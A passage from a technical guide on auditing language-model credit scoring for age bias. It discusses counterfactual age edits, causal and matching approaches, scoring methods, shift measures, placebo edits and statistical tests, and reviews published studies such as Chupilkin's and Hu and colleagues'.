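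With a moderate link between gender and account status, the paper's index of unequal approval fell from 0.321 to 0.040, where values above 0.25 count as unfair by its rule of thumb. Accuracy barely changed. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.554 for the ordinary scorecard and 0.560 for the corrected one. With the strongest possible link, the corrected scorecard's coefficient fell to 0.491. But there were only 300 test loans, and the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary scorecard ran from 0.437 to 0.667, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

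The correction also meant that men and women with the same account status got different points. In Szepannek and Lübke's example, a woman with no current account loses 34 points and a man loses 13. The gap is about 20 points for every account status, and on this scorecard 20 points double the odds of repayment. If a lender applied the method to age, a 25-year-old would get more points for seven years in a job than a 50-year-old, because seven years is unusual at 25. There is a case for this, but the scorecard would have to use age to treat age groups fairly, and the lender would have to explain that to the 50-year-olds it turned down.

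The larger problem is that the results depend on a causal model that is hard to check. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) compared two causal models of the German Credit data that differed by a single arrow. The gap in approval rates between the sexes was 59.4 percentage points under one model and 17.0 under the other, and 21.7% of individual loan decisions differed between the two. The study examined gender, but agreeing on the arrows is unlikely to be easier for age, because age affects so many entries.

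Álvarez took the basic diagram from *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). The diagram covers sex, age, current account, savings, housing, and the amount and duration of the loan, but not time in the present job. A tester who used it to change the applicant's age would leave our 20-year-old with seven years in the same job.

Learning the causal arrows from the data is unreliable. The network in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* directly links sex and age, although neither causes the other. The link may reflect who borrowed from the bank, or the faulty sex column.

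*Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge* (2023) needs less information, since the researcher only has to know which variables age directly affects. It uses the German Credit data, split at age 25, to estimate the total effect of age on the recorded credit risk. This estimate could help a tester judge whether younger borrowers really are riskier, but the method does not produce altered applications for a language model to score.

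Researchers know that a causal model is right when they write it themselves and use it to generate the applicants. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) does this with invented applicants whose entries resemble those in German Credit, and tests several default-prediction models for bias by gender and ethnicity. The only prediction model that passed used no sensitive entries and relied on direct causes of default. This shows that the procedure can work, but the causal model for real applicants is unknown.

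In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compared changing only a person's race in a record with using a language model to fill in the consequences as well. They gave a small Llama model each record, asked what it would look like if the person's race were different, and told it to change only entries that race could plausibly affect. They then checked the answers against causal links they had estimated from the data.

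The generated records broke at least one of those links in 31.9% of cases in a dataset of children with possible urinary tract infections and 22.8% in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The researchers report no such rate for the plain flips, so we can't conclude from these figures that generated counterfactuals are more realistic. The check is also limited because it assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes.

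Anderson and colleagues compared how well plain flips and generated pairs worked for reducing bias. From each set, they calculated an adjustment to the internal workings of TabPFN, a model built for tables, and measured how much it changed the predictions' dependence on race. Adjustments from plain flips lowered this dependence by 0.089 to 0.154 in three of four settings and raised it by 0.165 in the fourth. Adjustments from generated pairs lowered it in all four, by 0.018 to 0.088, usually with less loss of accuracy. They suggest that plain flips may have produced unrealistic records, but note that the two sets also differed in size and filtering.

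The study covered race, not age, and TabPFN is not a language model that reads applications. Age adds another problem, because a model that rewrites a 45-year-old as a 20-year-old also has to change the applicant's finances and experience. If it makes the new applicant too poor or too inexperienced, the measured total effect will partly reflect stereotypes in the model that wrote the record, and a tester might attribute them to the model that scored it.

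### Comparing real applicants of different ages

The third remedy compares real applicants of different ages who have similar finances, instead of inventing people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (May 2026) argues for this approach because a plain flip can produce someone "who may not exist statistically". Its method puts the financial entries on a common scale, then matches each person with someone in the other group who has the same repayment outcome and the most similar entries. It can reject a match if the entries differ too much.

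The match is still a different person, and the two may differ in ways unrelated to the protected attribute. The paper includes this caveat: "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity." The shared repayment outcome is also only a rough guide, because two people can both repay even if one was a much riskier borrower.

Its test on German Credit also shows why the choice of entries to match matters. The protected attribute there is gender, and age is one of the financial entries that matched people should share. Anyone adapting the test to age would have to take age off that list and decide whether to match on time in the job. Matching on it brings the comparison closer to the direct effect, but few 20-year-olds will have a counterpart aged 45. Leaving it out makes matches easier to find but includes some of the indirect effect. Matching only on entries that age does not affect would aim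 at the total effect, but a credit file has very few such entries.

Matching may be most useful for checking whether a changed age is plausible. If a real 24-year-old has nearly the same entries as a 45-year-old, both ages are believable for both records. The tester can then give each record the other person's age and compare its scores before and after. This measures the direct effect of age, and the remaining differences between the two people don't matter because each record is compared only with itself. The method works only where close matches exist. The 45-year-old in the table could have a match aged 24, but not one aged 20.

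## Obtaining the scores and measuring the shift

Once the tester has two believable versions of each applicant, the model scores both. How the tester obtains the scores affects the smallest shift they can detect and which applicants drop out of the test.

### Three ways to get a score

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A tester can get a score by asking the model to write a number, by reading the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no", or by collecting many answers and counting them.

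The simplest option is to ask the model for a number. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* did this with loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. The prompt asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the borrower would repay in full, so a higher score meant a safer borrower. This works with any model, even if its token probabilities are private. But the written number doesn't show how close the model came to writing a different one, and it may be rounded. If a model only answers in steps of 0.05, a change of 0.02 will usually leave the answer the same and sometimes move it by 0.05.

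To use token probabilities, the tester ends the prompt with a question such as "Will this borrower default?" and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. These rarely add up to 1, because other tokens get some probability too, so the tester normalises them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Pan and colleagues scored their credit-card records in this way. The method gives a finely graded score from a single request, but it ignores the probability of any other answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, "no" 0.01, and words that begin a refusal the remaining 0.96, the normalised score is 0.75, which looks like a confident prediction of default. Recording the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities, here 0.04, would show that the model was unlikely to give either answer.

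Other formulas hide refusals differently. Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing credit risk estimates in the GEN-AI era*, asked GPT-4o to answer "low" or "high" and used 1 minus the probability of "low" as the probability of default. Any probability the model gives to another answer, such as a refusal, then counts as risk. *Accept or Deny?* compared the likelihoods of the permitted answers and took the most likely one, so a refusal could never appear in its results.

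The probability a model gives to "yes" can differ from the borrower's probability of default. If a borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting, "no" is always the better answer, so a model could reasonably give "yes" a probability near zero. The score can still rank borrowers correctly, but the tester has to check it against repayment records before treating it as a probability of default.

Counting answers relies on the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, it can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the share of "yes" answers is the score. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) tests repeated sampling on a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The rules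 in the prompt clearly made this borrower a medium risk, but in 100 runs per condition, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes answered "high". How often it did so depended strongly on the wording of the question. Telling it to review the debt ratio did not fix the errors.

The count also depends on how the tester reads the replies. With one wording, some replies began with "High risk", went through the rules and ended with "Medium risk". These were errors if Garcia-Lorite and Merino counted the first classification, but every answer to that wording was correct if they read the whole reply.

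Counting answers is also imprecise. If the true share of "yes" answers is 30%, the share in 100 answers has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Detecting a shift of 0.012 for a single applicant would take about 23,000 answers at each age. Spreading the answers over many applicants helps, but when the model answers with one word, the token probabilities give the same information in one request.

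Refusals affect all three methods, because an incomplete pair has no score difference. Pan and colleagues kept only pairs with a readable answer in every condition. This removed at most 16 of 5,000 pairs from the credit-card data. In the criminal-records data, one model refused so often that only 1,430 pairs were left.

A model might score every applicant when their age is given as 45 but refuse to score a third of them when it is given as 75. Dropping the incomplete pairs would remove the applicants for whom age made the most difference, so it is better to report the refusals at each age as a separate result. If the lender would reject applicants the model refuses to score, the tester should also count the refusals as rejections.

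A tester checking a lender's system should use the lender's own method, since that produces the scores applicants actually get. Otherwise, token probabilities seem best where they are available.

### Turning the record into text

*Accept or Deny?* tested how serialization, the way an applicant's data is written as text, affects the results. In JSON, a common data format, an applicant might appear as "age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months". The GReaT format uses "age is 32, sex is female", and the LIFT format uses a full sentence, "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months".

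The study measured accuracy with the F1 score, averaged over the two answers. This score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. No format was always best. GReaT and LIFT gave the best results on the Ghanaian loans, but on the German Credit data the two models fine-tuned for finance did best with plainer lists and short text. The German results also varied much more than the others when the researchers reworded the prompt.

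It also found that the format changed the gaps between men and women, and that GReaT and LIFT tended to widen them. But it is hard to say how much of the variation between formats is real, because with only 200 test loans in the German data, chance alone can produce large gaps. A baseline that guessed at random had approval rates on that data that differed between men and women by 15 percentage points overall and by 38 among good borrowers. The biggest corresponding gaps for any untrained model given the same data in JSON were 13 and 16 points.

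Lavecchia and colleagues also compared two formats on German Credit, a structured list and a written description, and neither was consistently more accurate. But their printed examples also differ in content. The same 30-year-old man is a foreign worker in the list and a "domestic worker" in the description, which a language model could easily interpret as a housekeeper.

An age test is therefore worth repeating in a second format. If older applicants do worse in JSON but better in sentences, the tester can't attribute either result to age alone.

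### How well the scores predict default

Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, learns a weight for each entry from past loans. *JevRisk* compared it with a language-model system that had no labelled loans to learn from. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Labelled loans used | Home Credit | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100 | 0.559 | 0.571 |
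| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| Logistic regression | 61,694 / 262,992 | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| *JevRisk* | None | 0.628 | 0.651 |

The language model did about as well as a logistic regression trained on 1,000 loans at Home Credit and 3,000 at Lending Club. That is useful for a new lender, but an established one will have far more records to train on. None of the methods was given the ready-made credit scores a lender would normally have, so all the figures are lower than they would be with those scores.

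The results are less favourable in *Accept or Deny?*, where none of the ten untrained models beat logistic regression on records in JSON, and many approved or rejected nearly everyone. The paper concludes that the same is true for every format, although one caption mentions a few modest exceptions.

Lavecchia and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 or 250 past loans as examples in the prompt, so their models had both these and their general training to draw on. The Gini coefficient, where higher is better, was between 0.346 and 0.488 for the eight GPT-4o versions and 0.596 for logistic regression. Averaging the outcomes of the 50 most similar past loans gave 0.593.

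GPT-4o's probabilities were worse than its rankings. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment, so lower is better. Logistic regression scored 0.163, and the GPT-4o versions scored between 0.214 and 0.394. Giving every borrower in this file a 30% chance of default would score

$$0.3\times(1-0.3)^2+0.7\times(0-0.3)^2=0.21$$

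As probabilities, then, all eight versions were less accurate than the same number for everyone.

So if changing the applicant's age raises a GPT-4o score by 0.05, we can't read that as a prediction of five more defaults per hundred borrowers. It is safer to compare the shift with the spread of scores among applicants, or with the effect of another edit. A tester could report, for example, that being 25 instead of 45 raises an applicant's score as much as one extra late payment does. The shift is also harder to justify as good prediction when the score predicts so little. The tester can check whether age improves prediction by removing it from every application and seeing whether the AUC falls.

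Some scores are not probabilities. *JevRisk* multiplies the model's answer about the applicant by its answer about the applicant's occupation. For the labourer who scored 0.187, these answers were 0.52 and 0.36, respectively. For the state employee who scored 0.010, they were 0.20 and 0.05. If a change of age raised the answer about each applicant by 0.05, the labourer's score would rise by 0.018 and the state employee's by only 0.0025.

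### Three measures of the shift

Let $S_i$ be the score of applicant $i$ at the original age and $S_i'$ the score at the altered age. The difference is $d_i=S_i'-S_i$. Let $D_i$ and $D_i'$ be the decisions, accept or reject, that follow from the two scores. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{signed shift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i$$

$$\text{absolute shift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|d_i|$$

$$\text{decision-change rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[D_i'\neq D_i]$$

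The last formula counts 1 for each pair whose decisions differ and 0 for every other pair.

The *signed shift* shows which age does worse on average, but shifts in opposite directions cancel out. This happened when Pan and colleagues flipped the sex in income records. In 646 of about 5,000 pairs, one model's two predictions matched when it answered directly but differed when it reasoned first. It predicted the higher income for the man in 337 of these pairs and for the woman in 309, a net difference of only 28 pairs.

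The *absolute shift*, which Anderson and colleagues use as their fairness score, counts increases and decreases alike, so it can't show who benefits. It is also never negative, so any noise in the scores pushes it up.

The *decision-change rate* is closest to what matters to an applicant, but it misses any shift that doesn't move a score across the cut-off. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the gender in short biographies and asked models whether the person was a professor or a nurse. In one model, making the person female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40% on average. But the answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after harmless rewording, because most scores were far from the cut-off.

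### A worked example

The five pairs below are invented. In each pair, the original applicant is 45 and the altered copy is 25. The score is a probability of default, so a higher score means a riskier applicant. The lender rejects anyone who scores 0.50 or above.

| Applicant | Score at 25 | Score at 45 | Difference | Decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.30 | +0.04 | No |
| B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 | No |
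| C | 0.51 | 0.46 | +0.05 | Yes |
| D | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 | No |
| E | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.01 | No |

The differences add up to 0.06, so the signed shift is 0.06/5 = 0.012, and the model rates the younger version as slightly riskier on average. Without their signs, the differences add up to 0.12, so the absolute shift is 0.024, and one decision in five changes.

The decision-change rate depends heavily on the cut-off. No decision would change at 0.40, but two would change at 0.475, where being 25 would lose C the loan and gain it for E. A tester should use the lender's real cut-off or show the results for a range of cut-offs.

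Rounding matters just as much. If the model rounded every score to the nearest 0.05, applicants C and E would each get 0.50 at one age and 0.45 at the other, and the decision-change rate would double. If it rounded to the nearest 0.1, all five differences would disappear.

To judge whether the signed shift could be due to chance, we need the spread of the differences. Their standard deviation is 0.031, which gives a standard error of

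$$\frac{0.031}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 0.014$$

The signed shift is smaller than its standard error, so it can't be distinguished from zero. But with so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.027 to 0.051. The data are also compatible with a penalty of five percentage points for being 25, so it would be wrong to report that the model ignores age.

A larger test could settle the matter. The usual target is 80% power, which means that a test would detect a true shift of this size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is roughly

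$$N\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.0311}{0.012}\right)^2\approx 53$$

This assumes that the spread stays the same, but five pairs are too few to estimate the spread well. If the differences are roughly normal, the number of pairs needed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to more than 400. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many pairs.

Comparing each applicant's scores at both ages makes such small samples feasible. If the five scores at 25 and the five at 45 came from ten different people, the standard error would be 0.088 instead of 0.014, because scores vary far more between applicants than between ages for the same applicant.

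### How much shift noise can produce

The absolute shift in the example, 0.024, could arise without any effect of age. Suppose the model's readings of the same application vary around a fixed value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The difference between two independent readings is then also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Ignoring its sign, a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average size of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected absolute shift is

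$$\sqrt{2}\,s\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 1.13s$$

A model whose readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.021 would therefore show an absolute shift of 0.024 even if the two applications were identical. Adding applicants doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of this false shift more precise. Noise also changes decisions. If an applicant's usual score is one standard deviation from the cut-off, two readings will lead to different decisions about 27% of the time.

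Scoring each version $k$ times and averaging the scores reduces the false shift to $1.13s/\sqrt{k}$. With ten scores per version, the number Chupilkin used, it falls to about $0.36s$. The tester can measure the remaining false shift by scoring the unchanged application in two batches of ten and comparing the batch averages in the same way as the averages for the two ages.

Subtracting this noise from the absolute shift does not reliably correct for it, so it is better to reduce the noise first. Suppose every applicant's score truly rises by 0.02 and single readings have a standard deviation of 0.02. The absolute shift would average 0.028, and noise alone would produce an average of 0.023. Subtracting gives 0.005, only about a quarter of the true shift.

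Scoring each of 50 people ten times at each age gives 50 differences, not 500, because repeated scores don't add applicants. Treating them as 500 would make the standard error much too small. The tester should also alternate between the two ages when collecting scores, in case the company updates the model during the test.

### Placebo edits

Another way to remove this noise is to set the temperature to zero, as both Lavecchia and colleagues and Pan and colleagues did. The model then makes no random choices, so identical applications should get identical scores, although scores from models run by an outside company can still vary slightly.

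But the two applications in an age flip have different text, and some models change their score after almost any edit. Setting the temperature to zero only makes that change repeatable. If changing "45" to "25" always raises a score by 0.04, changing the loan from 3,000 to 3,001 Deutsche Marks might always do the same.

Yang and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases, which on its own looks like a serious gender effect. But the answer also changed in 14.1% of cases when they reworded one sentence in each question without changing the meaning. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance.

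They also used 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models to test whether controlling for random sampling was enough. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than rerunning the same text did. Twelve of these 14 effects were no longer significant when the researchers compared them with the effects of rewording. They also reran Tamkin and colleagues' decision prompts on Llama models, and none of the significant effects, including those of age, remained significant after the same comparison.

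A *placebo edit* must be about as large as the real one. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Changing the applicant's age alters only a token or two, so a placebo that rewrites a whole sentence would be too large and could hide a real age effect.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a test that inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same place in a prompt. Averaged over five models, F1 scores on a selection task rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Simply inserting a word there therefore did not explain the effect of the racial labels.

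A good placebo for an age flip is a one-year change, say from 45 to 46. This edit has the same form and position as the real one but almost no bearing on credit risk. Yang and colleagues used a similar edit, from 28 to 29, to check their method. The tester should avoid changes that cross a meaningful age, such as 17 to 18 or 64 to 65. A second placebo, such as changing one digit of an application number, would show how the model reacts to edits unrelated to age.

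Another useful check is to add two recent late payments, which should make any applicant look riskier. If the score doesn't move, the model is probably not using the application sensibly, and the absence of an age shift is no reassurance. Some of the models in *Accept or Deny?* that gave almost everyone the same answer would fail this check.

A placebo that rewords the text can change its meaning a little, which makes the comparison too strict. Yang and colleagues also stress that a result no larger than the placebo's does not prove that the attribute has no effect. The direction of the shifts matters as well as their size. For example, a one-year change in age might move scores up and down at random by 0.03, while the change from 45 to 25 raises every score by 0.01. The placebo would have the larger absolute shift, but only the change from 45 to 25 would consistently disadvantage younger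 applicants. The tester should therefore compare both the signed and the absolute shifts with those of the placebo.

### Tests and intervals

For the signed shift, the standard choice is a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error, as in the worked example. The absolute shift needs a different comparison because it is always above zero. Yang and colleagues subtract the size of the placebo change from the size of the real change for each prompt, and then test whether the average is above zero. For credit scores this becomes

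$$e_i=|d_i^{\text{age}}|-|d_i^{\text{placebo}}|$$

Suppose the placebo moved our five invented applicants by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The average of $e_i$ is then 0.024 − 0.018 = 0.006, and its standard error is also 0.006. An excess this large would occur by chance almost one time in five, so it is not evidence of an age effect.

McNemar's test checks whether the changed decisions favour one age. If age had no consistent effect, about half of them would go each way. The test gives the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If 12 applicants were refused the loan only at age 25 and three only at age 45, that probability is about 3.5%. For the split of 337 to 309 in Pan and colleagues' income records, it is more than 25%, so those changes do not clearly favour either sex.

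The *bootstrap* gives intervals for any of the measures. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the original pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After at least a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Anderson and colleagues keep both versions of a person together in every draw, which is essential here too. If each applicant has scores at 12 ages, all 12 should stay together. The applicant's placebo scores should stay with them, so that each draw gives a new value for the excess over the placebo.

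The bootstrap can't make up for a very small sample. In the worked example, about a third of the draws would leave out applicant C, the only one whose decision changed, and so give a decision-change rate of zero.

Testing 5,000 applicants with a single prompt can give a narrow interval for the shift under that prompt, but a differently worded prompt may give a different shift. I would be more convinced by a test of 500 applicants with several prompts.

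Multiple comparisons are another common source of false findings. Testing all 36 pairs of Tamkin and colleagues' nine ages at the 5% level would produce about two significant results on average even if age had no effect. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.14% here. Yang and colleagues applied it within groups of 12 tests, and only five of their 120 comparisons with rewording remained significant. The correction can hide real effects, especially when the tests overlap, as comparisons between the same nine ages do. It is usually better to choose one or two main comparisons before seeing any scores and treat the others as exploratory.

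### What to report

Readers can only judge an age-flip test if its report states:

- the model and version, the date, the temperature, and the full prompt, including how the record was turned into text
- which ages the test compared, and whether any other entry changed
- how the tester obtained the score, how finely it was rounded, and whether higher means riskier or safer
- the number of applicants, the number of readings of each version, and the refusals at each age
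- how well the score predicts default on the same kind of applicant
- the signed and absolute shifts with their intervals, and the decision changes in each direction at a stated cut-off
- the same measures for repeated scoring of identical text and for at least one placebo edit
- how many comparisons the tester made, which of them were planned, and any correction

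## What published tests have found about age

None of the tests in this section reports everything on that list. Some changed only the applicant's age, while others changed several characteristics and published one combined figure. Still others compared real borrowers of different ages, which can't show how a model uses age itself. Chupilkin provides the clearest result from changing only the age on a loan application.

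### Calling the same applicant "young" or "old"

Chupilkin described one set of finances in 32 ways, using every combination of five characteristics with two values each. Eighteen models rated each description ten times, which gave 5,760 credit ratings. The 32 descriptions form 16 counterfactual pairs, and the two descriptions in each pair differ only in the word "young" or "old". The reported age effect is the signed change in rating across these pairs, averaged over the models.

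"Old" applicants scored 0.41 points lower than "young" ones on the scale from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.71 points lower, and the average credit rating was 77.29. Chupilkin ran the same experiment with applications for a job interview and a rented flat:

| Change | Credit | Hiring | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young to old | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.09 |
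| Man to woman | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |
| White to Black | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
| Western to non-Western citizenship | −0.61 | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| No degree to undergraduate degree or higher | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |

Age had the smallest effect of the five in the credit test, about a quarter of the effect of a degree. The interval is slightly too narrow because it assumes the average is normally distributed, although there are only 18 models. The usual small-sample correction widens it to roughly 0.08 to 0.74, which still excludes zero. If age had no effect, a result this large would occur by chance one or two times in a hundred. That would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the table's 15 comparisons, which requires about one in 300. The hiring result would pass and is in the same direction, so a small average preference for "young" applicants is plausible.

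The average also hides differences between models. Chupilkin reports that the direction of the age effect varied from model to model, more than it did for sex, race or education. The width of the interval gives an idea of how much. The standard error is about 0.16, and with 18 models this implies that the individual effects had a standard deviation of

$$0.16\times\sqrt{18}\approx 0.7$$

If the effects were roughly normally distributed across models, about a quarter of the models would have rated the "old" applicant higher. Some of the spread is noise in each model's own ratings, but a lender still can't assume that its model matches the average and would have to test it.

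All 32 descriptions give the same finances, those of a fairly good applicant, so the test can't show how age affects the score of someone with missed payments or a low income. The descriptions also don't define "young" or "old", so it's unclear which ages the 0.41-point difference applies to. A model that took "old" to mean 75 might have treated a full-time job and a three-year loan as questionable.

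The study also has no placebo edit, so we don't know how far the ratings would have moved if the prompt had called the applicant "tall" or "short". Chupilkin checked whether the results held after leaving out each model in turn, weighting each developer equally and dropping the first of the ten ratings, but reports these checks only for sex, race and education. They would be useful for age too, because the average is so small that one or two models could have a large influence on it.

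Tamkin and colleagues' earlier study used exact ages, from 20 to 100, and found that Anthropic's Claude 2 tended to decide in favour of younger people. This matches the direction of Chupilkin's result, but the estimate covers 70 kinds of decision, most of them unrelated to credit. Other words in the prompts also sometimes changed with the age, and when Yang and colleagues reran the test on Llama models, they found no age effect beyond the effect of rewording the prompts.

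### Changed answers on the German Credit records

Hu and colleagues used real borrowers rather than an invented one. Their test contains 1,000 instances built from the German Credit data, which also has 1,000 loans. They asked 11 models whether each borrower was likely to default and compared the answer with the actual outcome. Then they changed the borrower's age, sex or race and checked whether the answer changed. They sorted borrowers into four categories by whether the first answer was correct and whether it stayed the same.

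The table below adds up these categories. "Correct" is the share of customers for whom the first answer was right, and "unstable" is the share whose answer changed.

| Model | Listed as a reasoning model | Correct | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Yes | 68.7% | 9.0% |
| DianJin-R1 | Yes | 69.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 49.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 48.5% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 49.0% | 30.4% |
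| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 | Yes | 45.3% | 66.2% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | Yes | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 4 | No | 52.9% | 95.3% |

We can learn little about age from these figures, alarming as they look, because Hu and colleagues publish no separate result for it. We can't tell whether age, sex or race caused a given change. The German Credit file doesn't record race, and they don't explain how they added it. They may have used the entry for foreign workers, which is coded backwards in the original file.

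Hu and colleagues print only one altered application in full. It describes a single man "aged 30-34 years" who wants 2,613 Deutsche Marks over 36 months for repairs. The age is a five-year band, and they don't say which bands they swapped. Moving an applicant to the next band up would be a much milder test than moving him to 70–74. The description also gives some of the file's codes as if they were quantities, such as "living at current residence for 2 years".

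Qwen3 correctly predicted that this man would repay, but it had predicted default for the original version and all the other altered versions. Hu and colleagues quote its reasoning as a sign that sensitive characteristics affected the answer, but the quoted passage doesn't explain the change. In it, Qwen3 considers whether being single might be a "slight negative", which would make default more likely, and it doesn't mention age. The passage does mention "the examples", and the average prompt in this test was several times as long as the printed description, so the prompts probably described other customers as well.

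#### How much of the instability is chance

Hu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 for every model that allowed it, so a model could give different answers to identical text. They do not report rerunning the unaltered application, which would have shown how often this happened. We can still work out how much instability chance could produce.

Suppose a model ignores age, sex and race completely and answers "yes" to a given customer with probability $p$ each time. The tester collects one answer to the original and one to each of $m$ altered copies, and calls the customer unstable if any of the answers differ. The customer is stable only if all $m+1$ answers are "yes" or all are "no", so the probability of instability is

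$$1-p^{m+1}-(1-p)^{m+1}$$

The printed example mentions several altered versions, which is consistent with one each for age, sex and race. With three altered versions and a model that answers "yes" 10% of the time, the formula gives 34%. With a model equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", it gives 87.5%. Random sampling alone could therefore produce most of the figures in the table, although we don't know how random the models' answers actually were.

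Llama 4 is the exception. Its 95.3% is higher than a coin toss would produce with three altered copies, so randomness can't be the only cause. The model may have responded to the changes, or the altered applications may have differed from the originals in format, for example if only the altered ones gave the age as a band. Either way, a model that changes its answer for nearly every applicant doesn't give the lender usable predictions.

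#### Stable because it always says no

Fin-R1 was the most stable model, but it was right only 68.7% of the time. A model that always predicted repayment would be perfectly stable and right 70% of the time, because seven in ten borrowers in the German Credit file repaid.

We can compare its results with those of an imaginary model that never looks at the application. This model answers "no" (no default) 97.7% of the time and "yes" otherwise, at random. With three altered copies it would be unstable for 9.0% of customers, like Fin-R1. The rest of its results follow from the 70% of borrowers who repaid:

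| Category | Fin-R1 | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Correct but unstable | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Incorrect but stable | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Incorrect and unstable | 4.2% | 3.6% |

The match is very close, and nothing in these figures shows that Fin-R1 could distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. The match doesn't prove that Fin-R1 gave answers that didn't depend on the applications, since other patterns of answers could give similar totals, and we are assuming that the test used the whole file. Hu and colleagues praise Fin-R1 for both correctness and stability, and suggest that extra training makes fine-tuned models fairer, but the third fine-tuned model, XuanYuan-FinX1, was among the least stable. A simpler explanation for Fin-R1's results is that it nearly always gave the same answer. Publishing the share of "yes" answers for each model would show whether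 it did.

An earlier study gives an example of models responding properly to a relevant entry. In *Understanding Behaviour of Large Language Models for Short-term and Long-term Fairness Scenarios* (2023), Chafekar, Hussain and Cheong gave German Credit records to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked whether the bank should grant the loan. They fitted a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, to each model's answers. The remark about the applicant's credit history best separated acceptances from rejections. They then changed that remark and asked the models again.

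Giving applicants a history of late repayment raised GPT-4's rejections from 39.94% to 89.46%. For GPT-3.5, changing the remark to "critical account" produced a reported rise from 38.75% to 75.79%. The printed counts for GPT-3.5 give a larger rise, from 39% to 96%, so one of the two versions must be wrong. All these figures come from samples balanced between acceptances and rejections, so they aren't rejection rates for the whole file.

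Chafekar and colleagues stated each applicant's age in years in their prompts but did not vary it. Their result for late payments is still useful for judging the size of an age effect. If changing the age from 45 to 25 altered 5% of GPT-4's decisions, that would be about a tenth of the effect of a history of late payments.

### What happens when the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that these reasoning models are much less stable than others. They suggest that reasoning may lead models to give too much weight to sensitive characteristics, but the two most stable models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, are both on their list of reasoning models. On average, the answers of the six reasoning models changed for 43% of customers, compared with 46% for the other five models.

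That comparison depends heavily on Llama 4, and without it the average for the other models falls to 33%. The 11 models also differ in size, training and developer, so a difference between the two groups might have nothing to do with reasoning. A better test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.

Pan and colleagues tested three open models of about the same size, each with reasoning on and off. To turn reasoning off, they inserted an empty reasoning section into the model's reply, so that it went straight to the answer. In both conditions, they used the same credit-card records, changed the customer's sex, and asked whether the customer would default on the next payment.

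These tests did not change anyone's age. Their figures show how reasoning affects the result of a different change in a credit task, and we can only guess whether it would have the same effect on the result of changing age.

In the table, "created" counts pairs whose two answers matched without reasoning but differed with it, and "resolved" counts the reverse.

| Model | Pairs | Changed without reasoning | Changed with reasoning | Created | Resolved |
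|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4,996 | 24 (0.5%) | 106 (2.1%) | 105 | 23 |
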